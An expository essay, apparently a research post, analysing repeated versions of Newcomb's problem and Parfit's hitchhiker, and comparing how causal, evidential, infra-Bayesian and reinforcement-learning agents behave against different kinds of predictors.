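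One-boxing is therefore an investment of $1,000 that returns $1,000,000 a round later, and even a committed two-boxer would recommend it. The original problem was a paradox because one-boxing seemed to be evidence of the money without causing it to be there. In the repeated game, one-boxing does cause the money to be there, because the predictor judges by past choices. Setting the discount factor to zero removes the investment, but the paradox still doesn't return, since an agent that knows what the boxes contain will take both under causal and evidential decision theory alike.

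EDT and CDT can disagree again if the agent forgets its last choice. Suppose the agent cares only about the present round, cannot remember what it chose last time, and believes that it makes the same choice as in the previous round nine times in ten. Taking one box is then evidence that it took one box last time, and therefore that the opaque box is full. EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the single game with a predictor that is right nine times in ten.

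In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022, first presented in 2001), Schmidt-Petri uses the difference between one round and many to explain the philosophical dispute. He starts from David Lewis's demonstration that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game that Kimi K2.6 played against its copy, where taking one box corresponds to cooperating. He applies results from game theory and concludes that an agent should take both boxes in a single game and one box in a game that repeats indefinitely. Causal decision theorists would then be right about the single game and one-boxers about the repeated one, which he thinks helps to explain the intuitions on both sides.

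His conclusion about the repeated game is too strong if the predictor is a player with aims of its own. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) point out in *Facing the Grim Truth* that a repeated dilemma between sufficiently patient players has infinitely many equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), including permanent defection by both players. The agent therefore can't infer from patience alone that its one-boxing will be rewarded. It can if the predictor follows a known mechanical rule, because the game then becomes one person's decision problem with a definite best answer.

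Schmidt-Petri also argues that two players who maximise their payoffs in a symmetrical game will behave alike, so the predictor's success is unsurprising and requires no supernatural powers. This explains correct forecasts of two-boxing in the single game, but not how a predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers when both kinds of people play once, which is what puzzles readers of Nozick's story.

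### The last round

Suppose the agent and the predictor both know that the game lasts ten rounds, and that the box in round one is full. In round ten the agent takes both boxes, because no later round depends on that choice. If the predictor only looks up the previous choice, the agent still has reason to one-box in the earlier rounds. One-boxing in round nine fills the box for round ten, and the agent wants that box full even though it intends to take both. It therefore one-boxes nine times and collects $1,001,000 in the last round, for a total of $10,001,000 without discounting. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko note the same pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length against a program that cooperates until the player first defects. The best plan is to cooperate until the last round and defect there.

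The agent does worse against a predictor that reasons about the agent's motives. This predictor works out that the agent will take both boxes in round ten, so it leaves the opaque box empty in that round regardless of the agent's record. One-boxing in round nine therefore can't improve the round-ten payoff, and the agent takes both boxes in round nine too. The predictor foresees this and leaves the ninth box empty. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agent two-boxes ten times and leaves with $10,000.

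Demski argued against Kosoy that if an agent expects no more problems of this kind, it has no future incentive to take one box, and even a predictor with little computing power can predict this. He added that when the last interaction is predictable, the argument from future rewards "tends to unwind", so the agent loses the gains of many rounds, not just one.

Whether Demski is right depends on how far ahead the predictor reasons. He is wrong if the predictor mechanically follows the record of past choices, since the agent then earns an extra $1,000 by knowing which round is last. Suppose instead that the predictor carries the reasoning back three rounds, leaving the opaque box empty in each of them, and otherwise goes by the previous choice. The agent one-boxes for six rounds, takes both boxes in round seven while the opaque box is still full, and then gets $1,000 in each remaining round,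 for a total of $7,004,000. The agent loses about another million for each further step the predictor reasons back. Demski's claim about "many rounds" therefore holds only if the predictor does more than notice that the last round is near.

The backward induction argument also assumes causal decision theory's answer to the single game, because it requires an agent who would take both boxes in the final round. An evidential decision theorist who faced an accurate predictor in that round, and could not work out the prediction, would take only the opaque box. The predictor would then fill that box, and the backward induction could not start.

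A causal reasoner can also have reason to one-box if he doesn't know when the game will end. If each round is followed by another with probability c, there is no known last round to reason back from, and c acts as the discount factor. An agent that cares equally about all rounds should then one-box against the simplest record-reader whenever c exceeds 0.001. One programmer used this idea in a small version of the game. The player makes practice choices until the program has a good estimate of his habits, then plays a single real round without being told that practice is over. Since any round might still be practice, he has a reason to take one box in all of them.

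### A slow predictor and a faster agent

In this part of their exchange, Kosoy and Demski mostly discussed a predictor that learns from experience but has much less computing power than the agent. Demski feared that the agent might never settle on one choice. While it two-boxed, a model in which it controlled the predictor would predict more money from one-boxing. Once it one-boxed, a model in which the present box didn't depend on its choice would predict an extra $1,000 from two-boxing. Kosoy replied that the agent's model class can easily include such a weak predictor. The agent can learn that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box, and a patient agent will one-box for that long.

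Demski then considered an impatient agent whose meetings with the predictor are so far apart that the immediate $1,000 outweighs the later $1 million. If the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent a day and the predictor remembers only one choice, this happens when the meetings are more than 687 days apart. Such an agent takes both boxes every time. But Demski said that it might still prefer to have been the sort of agent that predictably takes one box, and would bind itself to one-box at the next meeting if it could.

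Kosoy answered that this agent should take both boxes, because it is assumed to prefer the small immediate gain from two-boxing to a large gain later. If it could make a commitment that the predictor could see, it would take both boxes today and still have a full box next time. Without that option, it has nothing to regret. For example, with a discount factor of 0.0005 per round and a first box that is full whatever the agent is like, permanent two-boxing is worth about $1,001,000, while permanent one-boxing is worth about $1,000,500.

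Demski compared the agent's position to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience that makes people abandon their own plans when the time comes, and suggested that some ways of discounting might be incorrect. The comparison fails if the predictor judges only by past choices. Viewed from today, one-boxing next round costs $1,000 × δ and gains $1,000,000 × δ², so the agent favors it in advance if δ > 0.001, which is the same condition it will face at the time. Its plan and its later choice therefore agree. They can conflict only when the predictor responds to something besides past choices, such as a visible commitment or the agent's program.

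Demski imagined that the predictor and the agent have each other's source code and some time to think before the first round. The predictor has learned from similar problems, so it may well be right the first time. An agent disposed to take one box would then find it full in the first round, so impatience gives no reason to prefer an empty box. Demski wanted a definition of regret, the shortfall from the best available strategy, that would count getting an empty box as a loss, so that an agent trained to reduce regret would learn to take one box. He accepted that if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random, a sufficiently impatient agent should take both boxes.

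Kosoy doubted that the new case was coherent, because an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could calculate the forecast and do the opposite. The predictor could not then be guaranteed to be right. She also asked how the agent could know that the predictor gets the first round right. If it had learned this from meeting many predictors one after another, it would again have learned a model in which one-boxing makes the money appear.

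Demski replied that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no special motive to. But it does have one if it finishes calculating the forecast and finds that it is "one box", because taking both boxes would then earn it an extra $1,000. This motive is harmless only if the agent has already decided, and Demski's own proposal was for the agent to decide early.

An agent that uses all its time to calculate before choosing cannot predictably take one box, because the slow predictor cannot follow its calculations that far. If the agent decides near the start, the predictor can see the decision in time. To learn when deciding early is worthwhile, the agent would spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems of the same kind, trying to maximise its score on each one separately. Over many of them, it could discover that deciding early raises its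 score when someone is predicting it. Demski admitted that the agent might discover this too late in a given case, and would then probably do best to take both boxes.

Kosoy found the idea "sort of reasonable" and showed how her own kind of learner might implement it. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state, including any random bits, and tries to simulate what it will do. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that require more computation than the predictor can manage. If it fails, the predictor may, for example, leave the box empty. The agent can then learn the hypothesis that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and takes one box. This hypothesis is an incomplete model, meaning that it specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The learner judges it by the payoff it guarantees, which here is $1,000,000 a round. The agent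 converges to taking one box and avoiding computationally demanding programs, provided that its model class allows computations to have effects outside the agent.

Both proposals treat thinking as an act with consequences, and in both the agent gains by staying easy to predict. Kosoy states that hers also requires that nobody can exploit the predictor. If the predictor filled the box whenever its simulation failed, the agent would do better to run a computation too demanding for the predictor to simulate, then take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

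Neither Kosoy nor Demski thought that an agent should one-box with every weak predictor. Kosoy had once joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment to the effect that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about.

### People in repeated rounds

No experiment seems to have had people play repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem against a predictor that used their past choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) came close. Its 201 participants played five rounds with $1 in a transparent box and either $3 or nothing in an opaque one. They believed that an AI system was predicting their choices, and they saw its forecast and the outcome after each round. In fact, each participant got the same forecast every time.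 For about half of them it was "one box", and the opaque box was always full. For the rest it was "both boxes", and the opaque box was always empty.

Two-boxing paid $1 more in both groups, and participants' choices could not affect later boxes. One-boxing fell to 30.6 per cent over the five rounds in the group whose box was always empty, but stayed roughly level in the group whose box was always full. One-boxers in the second group received $3 each round and saw the forecast confirmed, so they could not tell from their payoffs that taking both boxes would have paid $4. They could have learned this only by trying two-boxing, and five rounds gave them few chances to experiment.

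Duffy and colleagues tested something nearer to an investment in one's record, although in a prisoner's dilemma. Their 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 repeated games against a program that cooperated until the player first defected and then defected for the rest of the game. The players knew this rule, and they knew the probability that the game would continue after each round. Joint cooperation paid 75 points and joint defection 30, while a player who defected against a cooperating program got 120. Always cooperating is better than defecting at once if

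75 / (1 − δ) > 120 + 30δ / (1 − δ),

which gives δ > 0.5, where δ is the probability of continuing.

The players took future rounds into account, but imperfectly. As that probability rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of students who cooperated in the first round rose from about 10 to 76 per cent. Yet only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. About half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, when cooperating could no longer earn them anything.

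Experience made those pointless returns to cooperation rarer, but it made another mistake more common. Some players cooperated for a while and then defected in what they guessed would be the last round, although the chance of continuing was the same after every round. This pattern rose from 10 to 14 per cent of games among students and from 8 to 12 per cent among online workers between the first and second halves of the session. First-round mistakes were most common at continuation probabilities of 0.33 and 0.4, fairly near the threshold. With Newcomb's stakes the threshold would be 0.001, so people might find the investment much easier to recognise.

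## Repeated Newcomb's problem when the predictor knows the agent's probabilities

A policy-reading predictor knows the agent's probabilities but cannot foresee what the agent will choose when it randomizes. Learners that do well against a predictor that foresees their choices can do badly against this one because of how they experiment.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use self-driving cars to introduce the difficulty. Suppose that, in a trial, a car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better in the trial. The company then makes all its cars careful. Other drivers learn this and begin to cut in front of them, which makes journeys much longer than in the trial and removes some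 of the gain in safety. (Human drivers have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars on real roads.) The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it could not show how other drivers would behave once they knew the car was always careful.

### Payoffs that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's situation and act together determine the probabilities of each reward and each next situation. Bell and colleagues let these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. An act then has an expected payoff under every policy, including policies that never select it.

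In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 points and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whatever the agent then draws. This is the variant that Neal attributes to Scott Aaronson. The average payoffs are:

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

agent's income: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

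| Probability of one-boxing | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Agent's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the agent earns less the more often it two-boxes. The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10 a round.

### Why experiments favour two-boxing

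A value-based learner that starts with a probability p = 0.5 of one-boxing and tries both acts many times finds that one-boxing averages 5 points and two-boxing 10, so it lowers p. At p = 0.2 the averages are 2 and 7, and it lowers p again. It ends up always two-boxing for 5 points a round, when always one-boxing would have earned it 10. Its income falls along the way, but it doesn't connect the fall with its own probabilities because it only compares one act with the other.

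Exploring by chance draws makes this worse. The predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the draw and cannot foresee the result. The draw therefore affects the payoff only through the act it selects, a condition that failed when the predictor could foresee the choice. The agent's experiment correctly shows that, with this policy and these boxes, taking both is worth 5 more, and more data will only make the learner surer of this. The data are interventional in the sense CDT requires, and the learner ends up with CDT's answer. EDT gives the same answer to an agent that knows its own p, since the draw then gives it no further information about the box.

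Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly, without first estimating a value for each act. Bell and colleagues left them for later work, but a short calculation shows that the simplest kind moves p in the wrong direction. It raises the probability of acts that pay more than the alternatives, so it calculates the gradient of income with respect to p as 10p − (10p + 5) = −5. Income actually rises at a rate of 5 as p rises. The usual formula has the wrong sign because it omits the effect of p on the contents of the box.

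### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's probabilities converge, they converge to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act the policy selects is the best act, given that the agent has that policy. The result assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to, and that in the long run it almost always picks an act with the highest estimate. The proof is by contradiction. If the final policy still selected an inferior act, that act's estimate would eventually fall below another's, and the learner would shift away from the policy. The standard methods for updating estimates meet the accuracy condition if the learner keeps trying every act, its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and small changes in policy cause only small changes in payoffs.

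In the Newcomb example, two-boxing beats one-boxing at every p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which is also the policy that earns the least. A learner of this kind therefore cannot settle on the best policy, however long it plays.

The term comes from philosophy, where ratificationists distinguish the decision from the act it selects. In their view, which philosophers still dispute, a rational agent settles only on acts that still maximise expected utility once it takes its own decision into account. In the learning problem, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the act. These learners can therefore settle only on policies that a ratificationist would accept, although nobody programmed them to follow ratificationism.

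A ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs vary continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues derive this from a fixed-point theorem, but a simpler argument works when there are only two acts. Let p be the probability of choosing the first act. If the second act is at least as good when p = 0, always choosing it is ratifiable. If the first act is at least as good when p = 1, always choosing it is ratifiable. Otherwise, the first act is better at p = 0 and worse at p = 1, so the two acts are equally good at some value of p in between, and the policy with that value is ratifiable.

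Continuity is a reasonable assumption if the predictor works by sampling. Suppose it runs a copy of the agent once, with fresh random numbers, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. It then fills the box with probability exactly p. A predictor with a sharp cut-off breaks the assumption. If it fills the box whenever p is above one half, the agent's income for those values of p is 10 + 5(1 − p). Income approaches 12.5 as p falls towards one half but never reaches it, so no policy is best.

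All this concerns strong ratifiability, which compares the acts a policy selects with every available act. Bell and colleagues also define a weak form, which requires only that the acts a policy selects are equally good. Any policy that always selects the same act is therefore weakly ratifiable, including one that always one-boxes. They show that a learner that stops exploring can settle only on a weakly ratifiable policy. Such a learner might one-box forever, but only because its estimate of two-boxing is outdated. Suppose it tried two-boxing early on, when it rarely one-boxed, and got 5. If it now always one-boxes for 10, it never discovers that two-boxing would pay 15. This leaves it better off, because if it regularly two-boxed, its payoff would fall back towards 5.

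Even weak ratifiability can exclude the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, where p is the probability of choosing the first act, the payoff of both acts falls by 100 × (p − 1/2)², and the first act always pays 1 more than the second. The best mixture is p = 0.505, but a learner would not stay there because it would keep finding the first act better.

### Learners that settle badly or not at all

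Several policies can be ratifiable at once. In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent that draws from the same policy. Each gets 2 points if both choose a, 1 point if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, because each act is the best reply to itself. A learner that begins with b can therefore converge on b and get 1 point per round instead of 2. A third ratifiable policy chooses a with probability 1/3, which makes both acts worth 2/3 of a point. It is unstable, since a slight rise in the probability of a makes a the better act.

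In Death in Damascus, a story from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will come tomorrow for a man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. Bell and colleagues give survival 10 points and let Death know the man's probabilities but not which city he draws. If the man stays with probability p, staying earns him 10(1 − p) points on average and fleeing earns 10p. His income is 20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where he survives half the time. In this problem, the policy with the highest income is also the only ratifiable one.

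Some learners still can't reach it. A common design, ε-greedy, takes the act with the highest estimated payoff, except that with a small probability ε it tries something else. With ε = 0.05, its probabilities are always 0.95 and 0.05, so it can never give each city a probability of one half. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there and its rare flights to Aleppo usually succeed, so it switches to favouring Aleppo, and the same thing happens in reverse. Over many rounds it favours each city about half the time, but this doesn't help because Death knows each day which city it favours. It earns an average of 20 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95 a round when 5 was possible, and even less if ε is smaller.

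A softmax learner can do better because it mixes its acts more smoothly. It chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(estimate ÷ temperature), so it chooses almost evenly at a high temperature and almost always takes the act with the highest estimate at a low one. Bell and colleagues tested it on an uneven version of the story, in which going to Aleppo pays 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go there with probability 2/3, which earns about 6.67. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each of many cooling speeds. The learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but often missed it when cooling was fast.

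Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner converge. In the Repellor Problem, devised by Bell and colleagues, the learner almost surely never does. Three acts form a cycle, and each earns the probability with which the agent chooses the next one. If all three probabilities are at least 1/4, each act also earns a bonus, which is larger for acts the agent chooses more often. Mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy, and a calculation from their payoffs shows that it is also the best, at about 2 points a round. But if the learner chooses one act slightly more often than the others, that act earns a bigger bonus, so the learner chooses it more often still. Once some probability falls below 1/4, the bonus vanishes and the learner keeps shifting from one act to another around the cycle. No policy in this region earns more than a third of a point a round.

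Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same probabilities as the agent, in which a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs of each type, softmax and ε-greedy learners kept swinging between the acts, and the ε-greedy learner's swings grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither ever settles, but have no proof. Failing to settle does not harm the agent here. It wins as often as it loses, so its best policy is to always choose the same act, which guarantees a draw. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with equal probability, and this is the worst policy, losing an average of 3 a round. The ε-greedy learner in the simulation explored 1 per cent of the time, so it usually drew and lost only about 0.09 a round.

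### An unsettled learner that mostly takes one box

In the Newcomb example, the drift to two-boxing described above occurs only if the learner's estimates keep up with its current policy. An ε-greedy learner that averages over its whole history may behave quite differently.

Suppose the learner explores 5 per cent of the time. While it favours one-boxing, one-boxing pays 9.5 on average and two-boxing pays 14.5. While it favours two-boxing, one-boxing pays 0.5 on average and two-boxing pays 5.5. If it favours two-boxing from the start, it never has reason to change. But if it has favoured one-boxing for much of its history, its average for one-boxing is near 9.5. When it explores, its average for two-boxing rises above 9.5, and it switches. Two-boxing now pays only 5.5 on average, and the learner does it in nearly every round, so its average for two-boxing soon drops below its average for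 one-boxing and it switches back. Its average for one-boxing hardly changes, because it seldom one-boxes when one-boxing pays badly.

These movements can balance with the learner favouring one-boxing in about 94 per cent of rounds and earning about 9.5 a round. The learner reaches this balance if it has favoured one-boxing in more than about 6 per cent of its rounds so far. Otherwise, it ends up two-boxing permanently.

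This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only learners whose policies settle. It also fits another of Bell and colleagues' results. If exploration fades away and the share of rounds given to each act converges, then all acts that keep a positive share must yield the same reward when the agent always chooses them. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so the learner must end up choosing one of them in nearly every round. It can therefore one-box almost all the time without ever settling on a policy of one-boxing, and its early history determines whether it mostly one-boxes or two-boxes.

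### Which predictor Kosoy's claim covers

Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way that surprises it. That version is an ordinary Markov decision process, and a learner that explores enough will one-box. Kosoy's result and theirs concern different predictors, so they don't conflict, but "any" is too strong if the predictor knows the agent's probabilities.

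Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out its probabilities. But if the predictor also knows the seed for the program's random numbers, it can compute the program's actual choice, and the problem becomes an ordinary Newcomb's problem again.

An agent can discover from experience that a predictor responds to its probabilities if it varies them deliberately, although Kosoy doubted that it could. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability 0.2 for a hundred rounds and then 0.8 for another hundred. It finds the box full about 20 times in the first block and about 80 times in the second, but within each block the contents are independent of its actual choices. If the predictor foresaw the choices themselves, the contents would closely match them within each block as well. A predictor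 that relied on a long record of past choices would respond to the change only gradually. The agent also earns an average of 6 per round in the first block and 9 in the second. This gap is nearly five times the statistical error, so the agent can learn which policy earns more without any theory about predictors.

The learner must then assign payoffs to policies and treat the choice of p as its act. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly did this, and that such learners come to choose the best of the policies they consider. They add that researchers have begun to train systems to estimate income as a function of the whole policy, but say they do not know how practical this will be.

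### Choosing by the payoff a model guarantees

Kosoy and Alex Appel took another approach in infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may be an incomplete model, like the one Kosoy proposed for the slow predictor. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an endless string of binary digits, where a hypothesis might be that every second digit is zero, with no claim about the others. The hypothesis is represented by the set of all probability distributions that fit this claim. The set is convex, meaning any average of two members is also a member.

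The agent rates a policy under such a hypothesis by its lowest expected payoff over the distributions in the set. If it has several hypotheses, it weights these lowest payoffs by its prior probabilities and chooses the policy with the highest total. Aryal and colleagues give a simple example with two slot machines. Each round, an unknown mechanism resets the chance of winning on each machine, keeping it between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. The agent always plays the second machine, because its chance of winning is never below 0.4, even after a long run in which the first has paid better.

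Such caution would favour two-boxing if the forecast could be anything, because the worst case for a one-boxer is an empty box and a payoff of 0, while a two-boxer is sure of at least 5. Kosoy avoids this by assuming that a false forecast leads to infinite utility. The agent never sees a false forecast if the predictor is reliable, so its experience can't refute this odd assumption. A later version treats a false forecast as a contradiction. The set of distributions that allow it is empty, and the minimum over an empty set counts as infinite. In both versions, the worst case is always one in which the forecast is right.

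| Agent's policy | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10 | impossible | 10 |
| Always both boxes | impossible | 5 | 5 |

The agent therefore takes one box. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* sets this up for repeated play and concludes that a learner with this model in its model class must converge to one-boxing to have low regret. The result depends on the learner starting with the right hypothesis and being able to learn it.

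Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis permits for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. If V is the best payoff per round that the true hypothesis guarantees, regret over T rounds is T × V minus the learner's expected total payoff. For hypotheses that consist of linear constraints, they give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T, so with a hundred times as many rounds the shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. Slightly more general versions are computationally intractable. The permitted distributions depend on the option chosen, not on the probability of choosing it. The result would therefore cover a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities only if each option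 were itself a policy and the problem fitted their linear form.

The treatment of false forecasts has a similar restriction. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* defines a policy as a rule that selects one definite act after each observation, as does Kosoy and Appel's original construction. If the agent could toss a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, either forecast would have an even chance of being false. If false forecasts have infinite utility, tossing the coin would then look infinitely good. If a learner facing Bell and colleagues' predictor explored by making random choices that the predictor couldn't foresee, it would sometimes take both boxes and find 15 points. The model in the table treats that outcome as impossible, so one such round would refute it. The model suits a predictor that foresees acts, or an agent that never randomises.

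The approach also requires that the agent can detect the predictor's mistakes, a condition Kosoy calls pseudocausality. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. If it wrongly forecasts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box and can't show that the forecast was wrong. In the worst case this happens every round, so the agent can guarantee only the contents of the small box and has no reason to plan to one-box when the large box is full. A little noise removes the problem. If the large box is full by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a false forecast has only a 0.7 per cent chance of going untested for 500 rounds in a row, so over a long enough game the agent does best to one-box whenever it sees a full box.

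### The test of May 2026

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tried it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. Their predictor read the agent's probability p of one-boxing and had an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which equals p for a perfect predictor and one half for a useless one. The agent's expected payoff is 10 times this probability plus (1 − p), or:

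11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11)

The agent should therefore always one-box if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55 and always two-box if α is below it. It did so over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy. EDT switches at the same threshold when the opaque prize is ten times the transparent one. Aryal and colleagues accept that EDT also one-boxes here, but they think it does so for the wrong reason.

The agent had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Aryal and colleagues say there was "nothing to be learned" in this setting, and the agent did not update its beliefs between episodes. It computed the expected payoff of each policy on a list and picked the highest. Caution had no effect, because each policy had a single expected payoff and no worse case to guard against. The test confirms that an agent that compares policies will one-box when that has the highest expected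 payoff, but it gives no evidence that an agent could learn to do so.

The same program did learn in a task with two slot machines and no predictor. One machine gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the player occasionally lost 1,000 points on the first machine. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent began 99 per cent sure that its world was safe, its median regret was about 610 points, against about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's prior matched, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of about 40 points, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

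### Whether this is still Bayesian expected-utility maximisation

If each hypothesis contains a single probability distribution, the infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues checked this by giving both agents the same hypotheses and the same random numbers in four tasks, and the results were identical. But the hypotheses that produce one-boxing in Kosoy's construction leave the forecast unspecified, and the agent maximises a guaranteed payoff instead of an expected one.

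An infra-Bayesian agent also learns from evidence differently than a Bayesian one. Kosoy told AXRP that how the agent should update on an event depends on its utility function and on what it would have done had the event not happened, neither of which matters under Bayes' rule. She presented infra-Bayesianism as the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory, and *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* describes it as an approximation to functional decision theory. By those descriptions, infra-Bayesianism is itself a new decision theory, so its success doesn't support the claim that an ordinary Bayesian agent can do without one.

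An ordinary Bayesian can handle this predictor if it treats the choice of p as its act. "The box is full with probability p" is then a simple hypothesis that it can confirm by varying p. It still maximises expected utility, but it has to choose among policies and carry out the one it picks, which standard theory doesn't tell it to do. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* similarly asked why, if Bayesian beliefs work badly with CDT, one shouldn't combine them with updateless decision theory instead. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism's main advantage is in environments outside the agent's model class. This matters when the predictor is too complex for the agent to model, but Bell and colleagues' predictor follows a one-line rule that the agent can model.

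## Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging

In Parfit's hitchhiker, unlike the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent finds out what the predictor has done before it chooses. The kind of learner that did well with an opaque box does badly here.

A traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she has no way of making him pay. Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him and that she is right 90 per cent of the time about what he would do in town. Before she arrives, his two possible plans have these expected values:

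plan to pay: 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100

plan to refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Planning to pay is better even if the driver is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Once in town, the traveller ends up with $1,000,000 if he refuses and $999,000 if he pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT, like CDT, then recommends refusing, because the traveller already knows he is safe and paying would lose him $1,000 without being evidence of a rescue. An agent that follows either theory and can predict what it will do in town cannot honestly promise to pay, so a driver who is good at detecting lies will leave it in the desert.

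### What the traveller learns in town

Suppose the traveller meets such a driver repeatedly and somehow survives each time she leaves him behind. If he is a value-based learner, he tracks the average payoff of each act in each situation, which is situation-by-situation learning. He has a choice only in town, where paying always yields $999,000 and refusing always yields $1,000,000. Trying each act once is therefore enough to convince him that refusing is better. The driver foresees his refusals and leaves him in the desert nine times out of ten, so his average payoff falls to $100,000 a round.

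The traveller never connects being left in the desert with his refusals to pay. When the driver leaves him behind, he makes no choice in town, so those rounds don't enter his average payoff for refusing. They lower only his estimate of the value of being in the desert, where he has nothing to decide. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, by contrast, the learner finds each empty box after choosing, so the empty boxes count against two-boxing. Crediting the traveller's acts with later payoffs doesn't help either, because the ride comes before the payment.

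The hitchhiker learns to refuse to pay through the driver's mistakes, because she never knowingly gives a ride to someone who will refuse. If he begins by tossing a coin in each round and she predicts the toss with 90 per cent accuracy, he reaches town and refuses about once in 20 rounds. This happens once in 200 rounds at 99 per cent accuracy and never if she predicts perfectly, since he would then reach town only when he was going to pay. In that case, he would keep paying if he started with a low estimate of the value of refusing, but with a high estimate he would intend to refuse every time and never leave the desert.

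His record does contain a clue about the driver. Suppose he now habitually refuses to pay but, as an experiment, decides to pay in one round out of forty. The driver foresees most of these experiments and gives him a ride, so he pays on about 19 per cent of his visits to town, although he meant to pay in only 2.5 per cent of rounds. A learner could notice this difference if it recorded how often it reached town, but not if it recorded only the average payoff of each act there.

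### The same problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares call Gary Drescher's transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem "precisely equivalent" to Parfit's hitchhiker. In this version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the small box on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees the large box full gets $1,000,000 if it takes only that box and $1,001,000 if it takes both, while an agent that sees it empty gets $1,000. Each payoff is $1,000 higher than the corresponding payoff in the hitchhiker problem.

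According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is that a rational agent facing two full boxes takes both, yet many people feel that the traveller should pay. They suggest that people focus on the visible money in one story and on death in the other, and that a traveller who doesn't pay also seems to betray someone who saved his life. A learner's averages don't include gratitude, so the learner treats the two problems alike. If it learns about each situation separately, it takes both boxes whenever it sees them full, and after that it seldom sees them full.

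### Learning the value of a whole plan

The traveller does much better if he learns the value of complete plans. Before each round he settles on paying or refusing, carries this out if he gets to town, and credits the plan with whatever happens in the round, including being stranded. This is whole-plan learning. Suppose he tries each plan ten times and the driver makes exactly her usual share of mistakes:

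| Plan | Rounds | Rides | Average per visit to town | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 9 | $999,000 | $899,100 |
| Refuse | 10 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

From this same record, a situation-by-situation learner compares the averages per visit and learns to refuse, while a whole-plan learner compares the averages per round and learns to pay.

### A way of learning or a decision theory

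The second learner may not be evidence that ordinary learning is enough. Updateless decision theory also rates complete plans, so whole-plan learning might be the same theory under another name.

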